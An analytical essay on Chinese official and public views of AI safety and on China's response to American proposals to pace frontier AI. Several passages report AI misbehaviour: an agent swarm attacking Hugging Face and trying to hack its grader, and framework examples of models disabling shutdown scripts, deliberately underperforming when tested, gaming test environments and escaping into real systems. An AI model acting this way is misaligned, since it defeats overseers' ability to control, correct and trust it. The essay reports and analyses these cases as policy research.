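# How AI safety is seen in China, and how foreign framing affects its willingness to slow frontier AI

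## The proposals to slow AI, and who speaks for China

Since 2023, scientists, employees of AI companies and, more recently, the heads of those companies, most of them American, have proposed that developers advance the most capable AI systems more slowly so that safety work can catch up. Chinese leaders also warn of the dangers of AI, more openly than they did a few years ago, but Chinese officials and senior advisers have rejected the American proposals. Some of that refusal may come from how Americans presented their case, and some from China being second to the United States in a field it wants to lead. These two causes are hard to separate, partly because foreign readers are often wrong about who in China is speaking.

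### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. In November 2026, American frontier models included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's weekly AI newsletter, listed Qwen4 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, among the new models from the same weeks.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The usual example is from July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that act by themselves over many steps) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the grader that was scoring them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small.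 He worries about a more capable swarm with the same faults, which he thinks could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little human involvement. A mild version already exists. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that enters Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and Amodei thinks this dynamic is the main cause of what he describes as drastically faster progress since the summer. In the full version, a model would build its successor without humans. Amodei thinks today's models cannot do that but may be able to soon. The danger is that development would move too fast for people to study one model before it had helped to make the next.

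Newspapers often use "pause" for measures that stop little. A true pause halts the training of new frontier models. A slowdown, or pacing, lets training continue at a deliberately reduced speed. A delayed release only keeps a finished model from customers, and the company can still use it in-house, including to build the next one. Anthropic's measures of November 2026 combine a slowdown with a delayed release. The company moved the pretraining of its next model (the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities) from November to January, and it put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at flagging misuse. UA.News, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), headlined this as "a six-week pause", although it also reported that smaller internal research continued. OpenAI came closer to a true pause in September, when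 it suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, but the suspension was temporary and applied only to OpenAI.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) also causes confusion because it covers both "safety", meaning that a system does no accidental harm, and "security", meaning protection against hostile or political threats. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee, at a meeting known as the Third Plenum, called on the country to establish an "AI *anquan* supervision and regulation system". This could refer to checking whether models misbehave or to guarding against hackers, leaks and subversive content, and the drafters may well have meant both.

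This is why specialists read the same documents differently. In December 2024 China's main AI developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed "AI *anquan* commitments". The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found them substantially similar to the commitments that companies from around the world had made at a summit in Seoul that May. *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), from China Media Project, presented the same pledge as a perfect example of Western readers imagining a convergence.

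### The proposals, 2023 to 2026

- **March 2023.** In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that MIRI (2026), in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, dates to 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, and its co-signatories asked all laboratories to stop training models stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.
- **October 2025.** The same institute gathered signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it.
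- **July 2026.** More than 1,300 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they urged the US government to back international efforts to pace automated AI development.
- **12 September 2026.** Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with a plan in three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among democratic countries, and then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian ones.
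- **30 November 2026.** Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation, among them a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and within hours Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people.

The requests became narrower and more technical over these three and a half years. The employees spoke of "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 28 July 2026). *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) observed that they left the mechanism open. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of strong ones. He compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called stopping or pausing infeasible and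 undesirable, and asked instead for a slowdown during what he regards as the most dangerous period. He wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic has set itself a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman propose that the ceiling rise as safety techniques improve, and that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. They suggest measuring the thresholds with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts the next word of a text, along with other tests. The main difference from Amodei's proposal is that he wants a law, while OpenAI wants an agreement among laboratories. Diario TI, drawing on other press reports, pointed out that OpenAI does not say who would check compliance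 or what would happen after a breach.

Amodei also attached conditions about China, which the earlier letters had not done. According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026), he wants the slowdown to go only as far as the American lead allows, since otherwise Chinese projects would overtake. To protect that lead, he wants the United States to keep denying China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against unauthorised distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* also lists protection against the theft of models. In November he again linked coordination with China on safety to "holding the line on export controls".

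None of these proposals came from the American government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chosen to lead the American side in AI talks with Beijing, said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A Chinese reader who assumes Amodei speaks for Washington is mistaking one person's view for the government's, as Americans often do with China.

### Who speaks for China

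Party, state, press and universities all produce statements on AI, and foreign reports tend to attribute the lot to "China" or "Beijing". Their weight varies enormously. Alice Miller, an analyst of Chinese politics whom The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) quotes, ties the authority of an official comment to the rank of whoever issues it. Applied to AI, her rule gives roughly this order:

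| Speaker | How far the words commit the state |
|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, the Politburo, decisions of the Central Committee | They set the line for everyone below |
| Ministries | They state the official position within their own field: Foreign Affairs towards other governments, State Security on espionage and hostile powers |
| The Cyberspace Administration (the internet regulator) and the standards committee TC260 | The regulator's final rules bind companies; TC260's standards spell out how to comply |
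| *People's Daily* | Editorials carry the authority of the Central Committee, signed articles much less |
| *Global Times*, *China Daily* | They show tone and permitted opinion, and now and then carry a signal |
| State and university think tanks | They advise, and may be repeating what officials already think |
| Academicians (members of the national academies) and other advisers | They speak for themselves, sometimes ahead of policy |
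| Companies | They commit themselves, within what the party tolerates |
| Technology press, ordinary users | They commit nobody |

The order of signatures on a Chinese regulation indicates how the ministries rank. When the rules for generative AI came out in July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration signed first and the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry, signed second, ahead of five other bodies. The Carnegie Endowment takes this as a sign that growth had become more important relative to control. Beijing's choice of delegates is also informative. For talks in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss AI safety, while the Chinese side consisted more of foreign-affairs officials with other priorities, and the talks stalled.

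A regulator's draft deserves less weight than its final text. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration proposed that developers guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs, which no developer could have done. Scholars held roundtables and published amendments, the search company Baidu and others lobbied quietly, and the July version reflected many of the scholars' suggestions. TC260 then wrote the technical detail. People in the lower half of the table had influenced an institution near the top. Professors rank low because their opinions are not yet policy, but they can still influence it.

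The distinctions are finer in the press. An editorial in *People's Daily* represents the view of the paper, and so of the Central Committee that sponsors it. Commentaries under the byline Zhong Sheng, a pun on "voice of the centre" or "voice of China", rank one step lower. The paper's international desk seems to write them as a team. 88 Bar's *Decoding the 'voice of China' through media reports* describes them as pointed but far more restrained about the United States than what outside scholars publish under their own names. *Global Times* belongs to *People's Daily* but has to earn its own money. Novasia ranks it at the bottom of official communication because it publishes professors and retired generals and hardly any influential policymakers. The Australian Institute of International Affairs, in *Providing "Chicken Soup for the Soul"*, says the propaganda system has also used *Global Times*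 to send deliberately vague signals, so readers cannot entirely dismiss it. *China Daily*, the state's English-language paper, also publishes opinion pieces by outside contributors. One such piece, *Conflicting views* (Khodachek and Leksyutina, 2026), contrasts Chinese initiatives on AI governance with American policy, and its argument does not bind any Chinese official.

The reception of Amodei's September essay shows how readers can confuse who speaks for China. *Global Times* described the essay as an attempt to curb China's AI development and "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". In the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto attributed the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping and then immediately quoted *Global Times*, which makes the tabloid and the head of state seem to be responding together. It would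 be unusual for Xi to comment on a company chief's essay, and the phrase more likely came from a commentator or a spokesman.

At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi warned the party's two dozen or so top leaders that AI could bring unprecedented risks and challenges. Officials and ministries take direction from such statements. The Carnegie Endowment noted in the same period that China was pursuing technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. In July 2026, in a speech that MIRI excerpts, Xi called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". Wording that is still in use after a year and appears in the leader's own speech is policy or close to it. By contrast, the *Global Times* article obliged no official to do anything, and the paper could drop its line without anyone in government having to explain why.

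Even a high-ranking speaker's meaning can be unclear. In DigiChina's *Forum*, where specialists discussed that July speech, one contributor could not tell whether talk of restricting Chinese open-source models came from worry about AI risk or about leaking know-how.

Some statements are hard to place in the table. Around the beginning of September 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that attacked Anthropic and named two principles for AI talks with Washington. The first was that negotiators should separate genuine security threats from mere technological competition, and the second was that America should prove that any rules also bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress reports that many observers took the post as Beijing's actual conditions, but warns against reading too much into it. The government can use a post like this to suggest terms and later disown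 them.

Think tanks and scientists matter to foreigners mostly because foreigners can reach them. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, whose purposes include giving policy advice, has held 14 rounds of unofficial dialogue on AI with the Brookings Institution in Washington since 2019. Scientists have gone further by building an institution, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared on the margins of the Paris AI summit in early 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it grew out of the concerns of a small group of researchers in the late 2010s. The association presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and its claim to strong government support is credible. Companies have less freedom to speak because the party now watches them closely. They may hesitate to depart from its unwritten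 norms even on frontier safety, so their silence about a foreign proposal is weak evidence of what their engineers think.

### How far behind Chinese models are

When DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released its R1 model in early 2025, the Carnegie Endowment judged that it was squarely at the global frontier. Assessments from late 2026 are less favorable to China. In a November essay, as reported by Freedom Bunker, Amodei estimated that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, and rarely more than a few months apart from each other. He is an interested party, but it is hard to say which way his interests would bias the estimate, since he has reason to call the lead thin if he wants to keep chip controls and sufficient if he wants his own side to slow down. Alberto had concluded in September that China was too far behind for a slowdown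 to endanger Western dominance.

Distillation makes the figure even less certain. Qubit reports that Anthropic has accused actors linked to Alibaba of using 151 million exchanges with Claude to copy its abilities into Qwen. If the accusation is true, China's standing depends partly on access to American models, and the gap could grow if American companies manage to cut off that access.

Amodei called his own six-week delay "very substantial", and by his figures it is, since it equals nearly a quarter of a six-month lead over China or about an eighth of a twelve-month one. But he also wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A lead of six to twelve months is too short to provide that. Export controls might lengthen it, as he hopes, but otherwise the rest of the time has to come from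 China slowing down as well.

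## What the Chinese state means by AI safety

Whether China would slow frontier AI development depends partly on what its government fears. Officials use the word *anquan* for the risks that an AI system might escape human control, that foreign enemies might use AI against the party, and that the United States might cut China off from the technology. Since 2023, the fear of losing control of AI has moved from expert documents into Xi Jinping's speeches. Binding rules for companies still deal mostly with political content, though this has begun to change.

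### The official texts from 2017 to 2026

Most of the English wording in this table comes from MIRI, Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), and, for April 2025, translator Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026).

| Text | Operative phrase | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|
| State Council's AI development plan, July 2017 | "safe, reliable and controllable" development | Ministries and local governments, as an industrial plan |
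| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | Nobody: principles offered to other governments |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | AI to be developed and used "in a manner that is safe" | Nobody |
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" | Party and ministries, which had to build such systems |
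| Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang at Davos, January 2025 | "reckless competition among countries" | Nobody |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | "improve systems and mechanisms for AI regulation" | Officials |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | "a widely recognized safety governance framework" | Nobody: a proposal to other governments |
| Xi Jinping in Shanghai, July 2026 | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" | Officials, as the line to follow |

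In September 2021, an expert advisory committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology issued six ethical norms for AI, including a call to keep AI "always under human control". Sheehan calls the norms soft law from a single ministry. Two years later, President Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which contained nearly the same words about human control.

"Controllable" had been in official use for longer, but Sheehan thinks the context shows that party leaders probably meant national security and sovereign control more than safe behaviour by the systems themselves. The safety formula they repeated for years came from the 2017 plan, an industrial programme to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030.

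China gave up little by signing the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI safety summit, since the declaration placed no new requirements on anyone. Chinese officials had often complained that other countries might shut them out of international rule-making, and Sheehan concedes that China's presence at the summit could have been geopolitical manoeuvring.

Sheehan puts more weight on the Third Plenum decision, and he interprets its ambiguous clause by looking at where the drafters placed it. The clause falls under national security, in a part on "public security governance", after food and drug safety and the monitoring of biological hazards. The decision deals with AI-generated content in another section. Sheehan infers that the leaders were thinking of large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics. This is a good argument against reading the clause as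 being about censorship, but it doesn't establish that the leaders had rogue AI in mind. The follow-up documents also differed. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an article in *People's Daily* called for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models.

In his speech at Davos, Ding Xuexiang proposed rules negotiated under the United Nations as the remedy for reckless competition in AI, but he did not propose that China or anyone else slow down in the meantime. The speech is easy to mistake for support for a slowdown because he warned that if such competition continued, the world would see a "gray rhino", meaning a large and obvious danger that everyone ignores. He is also widely quoted as saying that a driver who cannot rely on the brakes cannot accelerate with confidence, which makes safety a condition for going fast.

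Most of the stronger language in the table was addressed to foreign audiences. Ding spoke at Davos, the Initiative and the Action Plan were diplomatic proposals, and even Xi's 2026 speech opened an international conference. When Xi instructed his own officials at the Politburo session, he paired regulation with an order to "firmly retain the initiative" in developing and governing AI. The technical documents that Chinese standard-setters write for domestic use are the best evidence against the sceptical conclusion that loss of control is only a subject for diplomacy.

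### The three versions of the framework

TC260, the standards committee, has published a version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* relays law professor Wen Yuheng's summary of the versions. Version 1.0 covered faults in the technology and dangers in its use. Version 2.0 added knock-on effects, such as those on employment and ethics, and principles for trustworthy AI. Version 3.0 turned to agents and robots, which carry out tasks in the world.

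Version 1.0 already included loss of control as a remote possibility. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report, compares it with version 2.0. In 1.0 the drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that would acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. In 2.0 they added that a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence would come first. They also added a governing principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website later said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

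TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) describes incidents that had already happened. A box on unexpected autonomous behaviour covers models that rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and models that noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. It also covers models that exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, escaped it, and broke into real outside systems. The box names no company, but the last case closely resembles the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face two months earlier. A second box covers agents that begin cyberattacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate task.

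The preface to 3.0 goes further. It says that AI already shows signs of recursively improving itself and so accelerating its own progress, and that people should watch whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed "human anticipation and control" (人类的预判和掌控). Amodei published the same worry in the same week. Neither is likely to have copied the other, since a framework with dozens of contributors takes months to write.

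The document includes a risk-management scheme for agents, which OhmyNews compares to a personnel department. Each agent gets its own identity and the fewest permissions it can work with, and a human has to approve its riskier operations. When the agent is retired, the operator revokes its credentials and ends any processes still running. These are sensible controls for an agent in a company's accounts department, but they would do less against a system capable of the leap in intelligence described in 2.0.

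The treatment of biological misuse changed less, because the drafters had covered it early. Version 1.0 already warned that AI could make it much easier for people without expertise to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Version 2.0 traced this risk to training text, which contains basic knowledge about such weapons that extremists might extract. OhmyNews judges that 3.0 includes all the catastrophic risks found in the American debate. On this subject, Chinese regulators would learn little from a foreign proposal that they have not already heard from their own advisers.

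The same list of risks in 3.0 includes the danger that "certain countries" will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. The document classes this as a safety problem inherent in AI, alongside faulty chips and insecure software components. According to OhmyNews, it later makes respect for national sovereignty a standard of trustworthy AI, together with a right not to be forced to take sides. The slowdown Amodei proposes depends on keeping chips from China, so on this list's terms it would reduce one risk by making another worse.

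### Which parts anyone has to obey

Companies do not have to obey the framework itself. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), version 3.0 is meant to build consensus and improve the capacity to prevent risks. OhmyNews reports that the framework influences companies later, by feeding into national standards, which feed into detailed rules for each industry and then into how companies grade their own risks. TC260 organised 26 research institutes, universities and companies to draft it, so the firms that will have to comply with the resulting rules often know what to expect.

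Loss of control has now moved part of the way down this chain. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the economic planner and the industry ministry jointly issued a policy on AI agents that lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Regulators have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety consultancy Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, says it would be the first of its kind in the world. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. "Operational" loss of control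 is a much smaller problem than an AI competing with humans for power, but an inspector can check for it.

The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, also covers AI. Its new Article 20 deals with support for research, ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The Taiwanese political scientist 洪 (2026), in *評析近期中國將人工智慧納入《網路安全法》對民主、法治與人權的衝擊*, objects that the article gives individuals no right to privacy, to information or to a remedy, and that its main purpose is regime stability. The article is also thin as a safety measure because it directs the state to act but leaves developers' obligations to later rules.

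The most detailed duties concern content. Before a company can legally launch a model in China, it must file the model with the Cyberspace Administration and meet the regulator's standards. The China Media Project examined a set of standards released in March 2025 that took effect that November. They require developers to filter their training data and keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. The questions cover 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" such as undermining national unity and endangering national security. One collection of sample questions, produced partly by a body that helped draft the standards, treats Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity.

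State researchers have been cautious about the more speculative dangers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published its 2025 report on AI safety, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, in January 2026. The foreword describes a "development flywheel" in which innovation and application drive each other, and calls on industry to build a "safety core" into it. The newsletter ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* lists "value alignment lapses", meaning failures to make a system pursue what people want, among the "unknown risks" of fast-improving models.

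CAICT's own testing has become narrower over time. In April 2024 its safety benchmark included a model's "appeal for power" and its "inclination for anti-humanity". The update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. In the later report, ChinAI again found only hallucination results from the benchmark, with all fifteen models above 10 percent. This is probably because CAICT writes for industry, and a company can measure and reduce hallucination this year, while nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model seeks power. CAICT's researchers know the foreign research well and cite it, but they have not made the risks it describes a top priority.

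### The minister's six risks

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, the minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, published his own account of what AI threatens. It came out in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration. As JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reproduces them, his six risks are:

- **Politics.** Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict, which threatens China's "political, institutional and ideological security" (in the translation of China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026)).
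- **Cyberattack.** Models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber find software flaws on an industrial scale and endanger critical infrastructure.
- **Espionage.** Foreign agencies gather data with AI, and careless Chinese users feed secrets into foreign products.
- **Monopoly.** Countries with a lead in AI use sanctions lists, technology controls and closed models to hold others back.
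- **Social order.** Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions outrun the law.
- **War.** Whoever has the better algorithms can seize the initiative on the battlefield.

In nearly all of the six, the danger is a person or state with bad intentions. Loss of control is not among them. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, observed that Chen views the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. He did not mention the American calls to slow down.

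Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* lists the party's overall leadership first among Chen's remedies, followed by better coordination among departments and a platform for supervising AI security. Chen also wants more research on chips and other core technology, so part of his response to the dangers of AI is for China to develop more AI. In the opening of the essay, which Cowhig translated, he calls innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement".

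Chen's essay may not fully represent the state's view. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* described it as Beijing's highest-level and most detailed statement on AI security to date. It may well be the most detailed, but Xi, who outranks Chen, had already spoken in Shanghai in July and warned about loss of control. Chen runs the ministry responsible for catching spies, so he will tend to see AI as a tool for spies. In the same week, the Foreign Ministry had a different emphasis. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called on countries to strengthen safeguards promptly so that AI does not get "out of control", as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported.

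Still, Chen's thinking extends beyond his ministry. *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (People's Daily, 2026) had called AI a "key variable" in national security three months before Chen's essay. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, reads the essay as a red line for the coming talks with Washington, meaning that China will not trade political security for an international safety agreement (World Journal, citing *The New York Times*). Chen does not say this explicitly, and he also asks for deeper international cooperation. Gao is inferring how a government would behave if it took Chen's list seriously, and his inference is plausible.

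### Is there real movement on catastrophic risk?

Matt Sheehan and the China Media Project have given opposite accounts of what the Chinese state means by AI safety, partly because they start from different documents. Sheehan wrote in August 2024 that there was mounting evidence that China shares the concern about catastrophic AI risks, first among elite scientists and then in policy. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), he and Singer found more evidence in Framework 2.0. They highlight the growing concern in that document about loss of control and about the abuse of open-source models, whose safeguards users can remove.

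The China Media Project replied in July 2025, before version 2.0 came out. It argued that the party decides what "safe" means in practice, and that the party counts as safe some practices that a freer society would call unsafe. It did not deny that Chinese scientists worry about catastrophe. It then made a harmless request to three Chinese chatbots, asking in English for exchange programmes on Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave no programmes and praised government policy. Alibaba's Qwen suggested a few and added remarks about national unity.

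Ten of the 17 companies that signed the *anquan* commitments of December 2024 had contributed to the content standards, as had two scientists who had written about international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer. The China Media Project takes this as a sign that the commitments were primarily about political security. But it also fits Sheehan's view, since people who write about rogue AI and also help write rules on ideology may regard both as part of their job.

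Judging by the documents, the China Media Project was right about what bound companies in 2025. A developer could fail to launch a chatbot because of the chatbot's answers about Taiwan, while the passages on AI seeking power were in a voluntary framework. Sheehan was right about the direction of policy. The framework's warnings have since become more concrete with each version, and developers' duties under the policy on agents now cover a modest form of loss of control. His reading of the Third Plenum also holds up reasonably well, because the system that followed includes monitoring and emergency response as well as censorship.

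The political part of AI safety has not shrunk as other risks have been added. OhmyNews notes that Framework 3.0 also lists "cognitive warfare", illegal information that threatens the country's ideology, and personalised feeds that shut people inside their own opinions. Sheehan and Singer wrote of the party's "unwavering focus" on information content. Tse says that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". That is probably true of the experts, but it understates how much priorities matter when a regulator has to decide which models to stop. If the Cyberspace Administration ever refused to file a politically compliant model because it was too capable at hacking or biology, outsiders would learn more about its priorities than they would from a fourth version of the framework.

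### Whether any text limits the speed of development

The official slogan is that China gives equal weight to development and safety (发展与安全并重). *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (Chen, 2026) reminded officials in April that a related formula, about coordinating the two, is one of the principles of the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030. The slogan could in principle justify slowing down when the two conflict, but Framework 3.0 follows it immediately with the statement that promoting innovation and development is the "first priority" (第一要务). Sheehan quotes an older party saying that policy advisers like to repeat, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," which implies that a slowdown is itself a safety risk.

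Officials do talk about the speed of AI development. Xi introduced his warning about loss of control by saying that AI was advancing "at a staggering speed", and Guo spoke of "incredible speed" in September. Both concluded that safeguards must improve quickly. The preface to Framework 3.0 comes closest to treating speed as a danger in its own right, and it calls for attention and vigilance. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in 2023 that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". He was asking for better testing and evaluation of AI over its whole life cycle, which suggests he meant a way to shut off a dangerous system more than a limit on building the next one.

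None of these statements calls for developers to train new models more slowly. The filing requirement can delay a release, but it doesn't slow training. The principles of Framework 3.0 call for timely measures against risks to human survival, and for research into common norms for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI. An official could cite both passages to argue for a slowdown without contradicting the party line, although neither passage proposes one.

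For now, officials describe the regulator's task as keeping up. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the bodies that worked on 3.0, explained that regulators let companies experiment in a supervised "sandbox", with room for mistakes, and revise the rules as the technology changes. The official phrase is *suixing banpao* (随行伴跑), to go along and run beside.

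## What the Chinese public thinks about AI risk

People in mainland China who answer surveys about AI are far more positive about it than Americans are. But someone can expect to benefit from AI, trust the institutions that run it, worry about one of its harms, and still want developers to go more slowly, so these results don't show that the respondents would oppose a slowdown. Pollsters have asked them about benefits, trust and worries, but no published survey appears to include a question for people in mainland China about whether AI development should slow down.

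### What pollsters asked

The best direct comparison with the United States is in Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025). Edelman, a public relations company, surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of five countries between 17 and 27 October 2025. It asked them to rate their feelings about the growing use of AI on a five-point scale, and counted the top two points as embracing it and the bottom two as rejecting it.

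The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran a much larger study, also online, of 48,340 people in 47 countries. The fieldwork lasted from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) summarizes the results for China but doesn't include American figures.

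The polling company Ipsos asks people every year whether they agree with statements such as "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me excited". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* draws on the Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries from 21 March to 4 April 2025. Ipsos supplied the Chinese data to Stanford, and they may not appear in Ipsos's own reports. In the table below, the excitement figures come from Stanford's report, as cited in openDemocracy's *Understanding China’s pragmatic AI optimism*, and all the other figures come from Edelman.

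| Attitude | Answer | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting benefits | Excited about AI | 84% | 38% |
| | Embrace its growing use | 54% | 17% |
| | Reject its growing use | 10% | 49% |
| Trust | Trust AI | 87% | 32% |
| | Trust scientists or AI researchers to tell the truth about generative AI | 87% | 53% |
| | Trust chief executives to do so | 83% | 27% |
| Worry about a particular harm | Generative AI will leave "people like me" behind (poorest quarter) | 36% | 65% |
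| | The same (richest quarter) | 21% | 47% |
| Wanting a slowdown | No question | – | – |

The other surveys' findings on benefits match those in the table. In the KPMG study, 89% of Chinese respondents expected AI to deliver a range of benefits, and only 10% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Ipsos (2026) found that 77% of respondents in China expected that greater use of AI would improve the economy.

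Many Chinese people are optimistic about AI but also worried about it. In the same KPMG study, 67% of Chinese respondents were concerned about negative outcomes from AI, 62% reported inaccurate results, and 70% were unsure whether they could trust what they saw online because it might be AI-generated. These responses are about errors and fakes. The published figures do not show how many Chinese people fear losing control of AI, which is the main concern of people who propose a slowdown.

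Trust in AI is also different from trust in the people who govern it. Ipsos asked people whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, but Stanford HAI's chart of the results does not include China. Americans had the least trust of any country in the chart, at 31%. The nearest measure for China is KPMG's finding that 69% of respondents there consider current safeguards sufficient. Edelman (2026) has a broader index, which averages the shares of people who trust business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations. China scored 80, tied with the United Arab Emirates for the highest score, and the United States scored 47.

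KPMG found that 63% of Chinese respondents think AI needs regulation, but this is not necessarily support for a slowdown. Regulation need not limit the speed of development, and China's rules so far do not. More than two thirds of respondents also call the present safeguards sufficient, so many evidently want regulation and believe they already have it. A survey by Ipsos and Google came slightly closer to asking about a slowdown. It had people choose between advancing science and medicine through AI and protecting industries through regulation. Worldwide, 58% preferred advancing science, but the results did not include China, and the question was not about frontier models.

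### Which way the errors run

The survey samples probably make China look more enthusiastic about AI than it is. Stanford HAI cautions that online surveys in emerging economies can include too many young, urban and educated people, who tend to use AI more. About 451 million Chinese live in rural areas, according to openDemocracy. In Edelman's results, poorer respondents were more likely to expect AI to leave them behind, which suggests that a more representative sample would be less enthusiastic. The KPMG study found that differences between countries persisted after controlling for age and education, so the samples cannot explain the whole gap with America. But these controls cannot capture the opinions of rural people who never take online surveys.

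Political caution also biases answers in favor of AI. The Chinese state promotes AI as a national priority, so respondents who are unsure who will see their answers have good reason to say that they approve of AI and that the safeguards are adequate. Pollsters also leave out some questions. Edelman asked people in the other four countries whether they trusted government leaders to tell the truth about generative AI, but did not ask this in China. If a pollster did ask about a slowdown, cautious respondents would probably repeat the government's current position, and might change their answers as soon as that position changed.

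Translation may also exaggerate concern about frontier AI. *Anquan* also means security, so a respondent might be thinking of stolen passwords or foreign spies. The word for risk, *fengxian* (风险), is about as broad in official use. A high figure for worry about AI "safety" or "risk" in China would therefore be weak evidence that people fear catastrophe.

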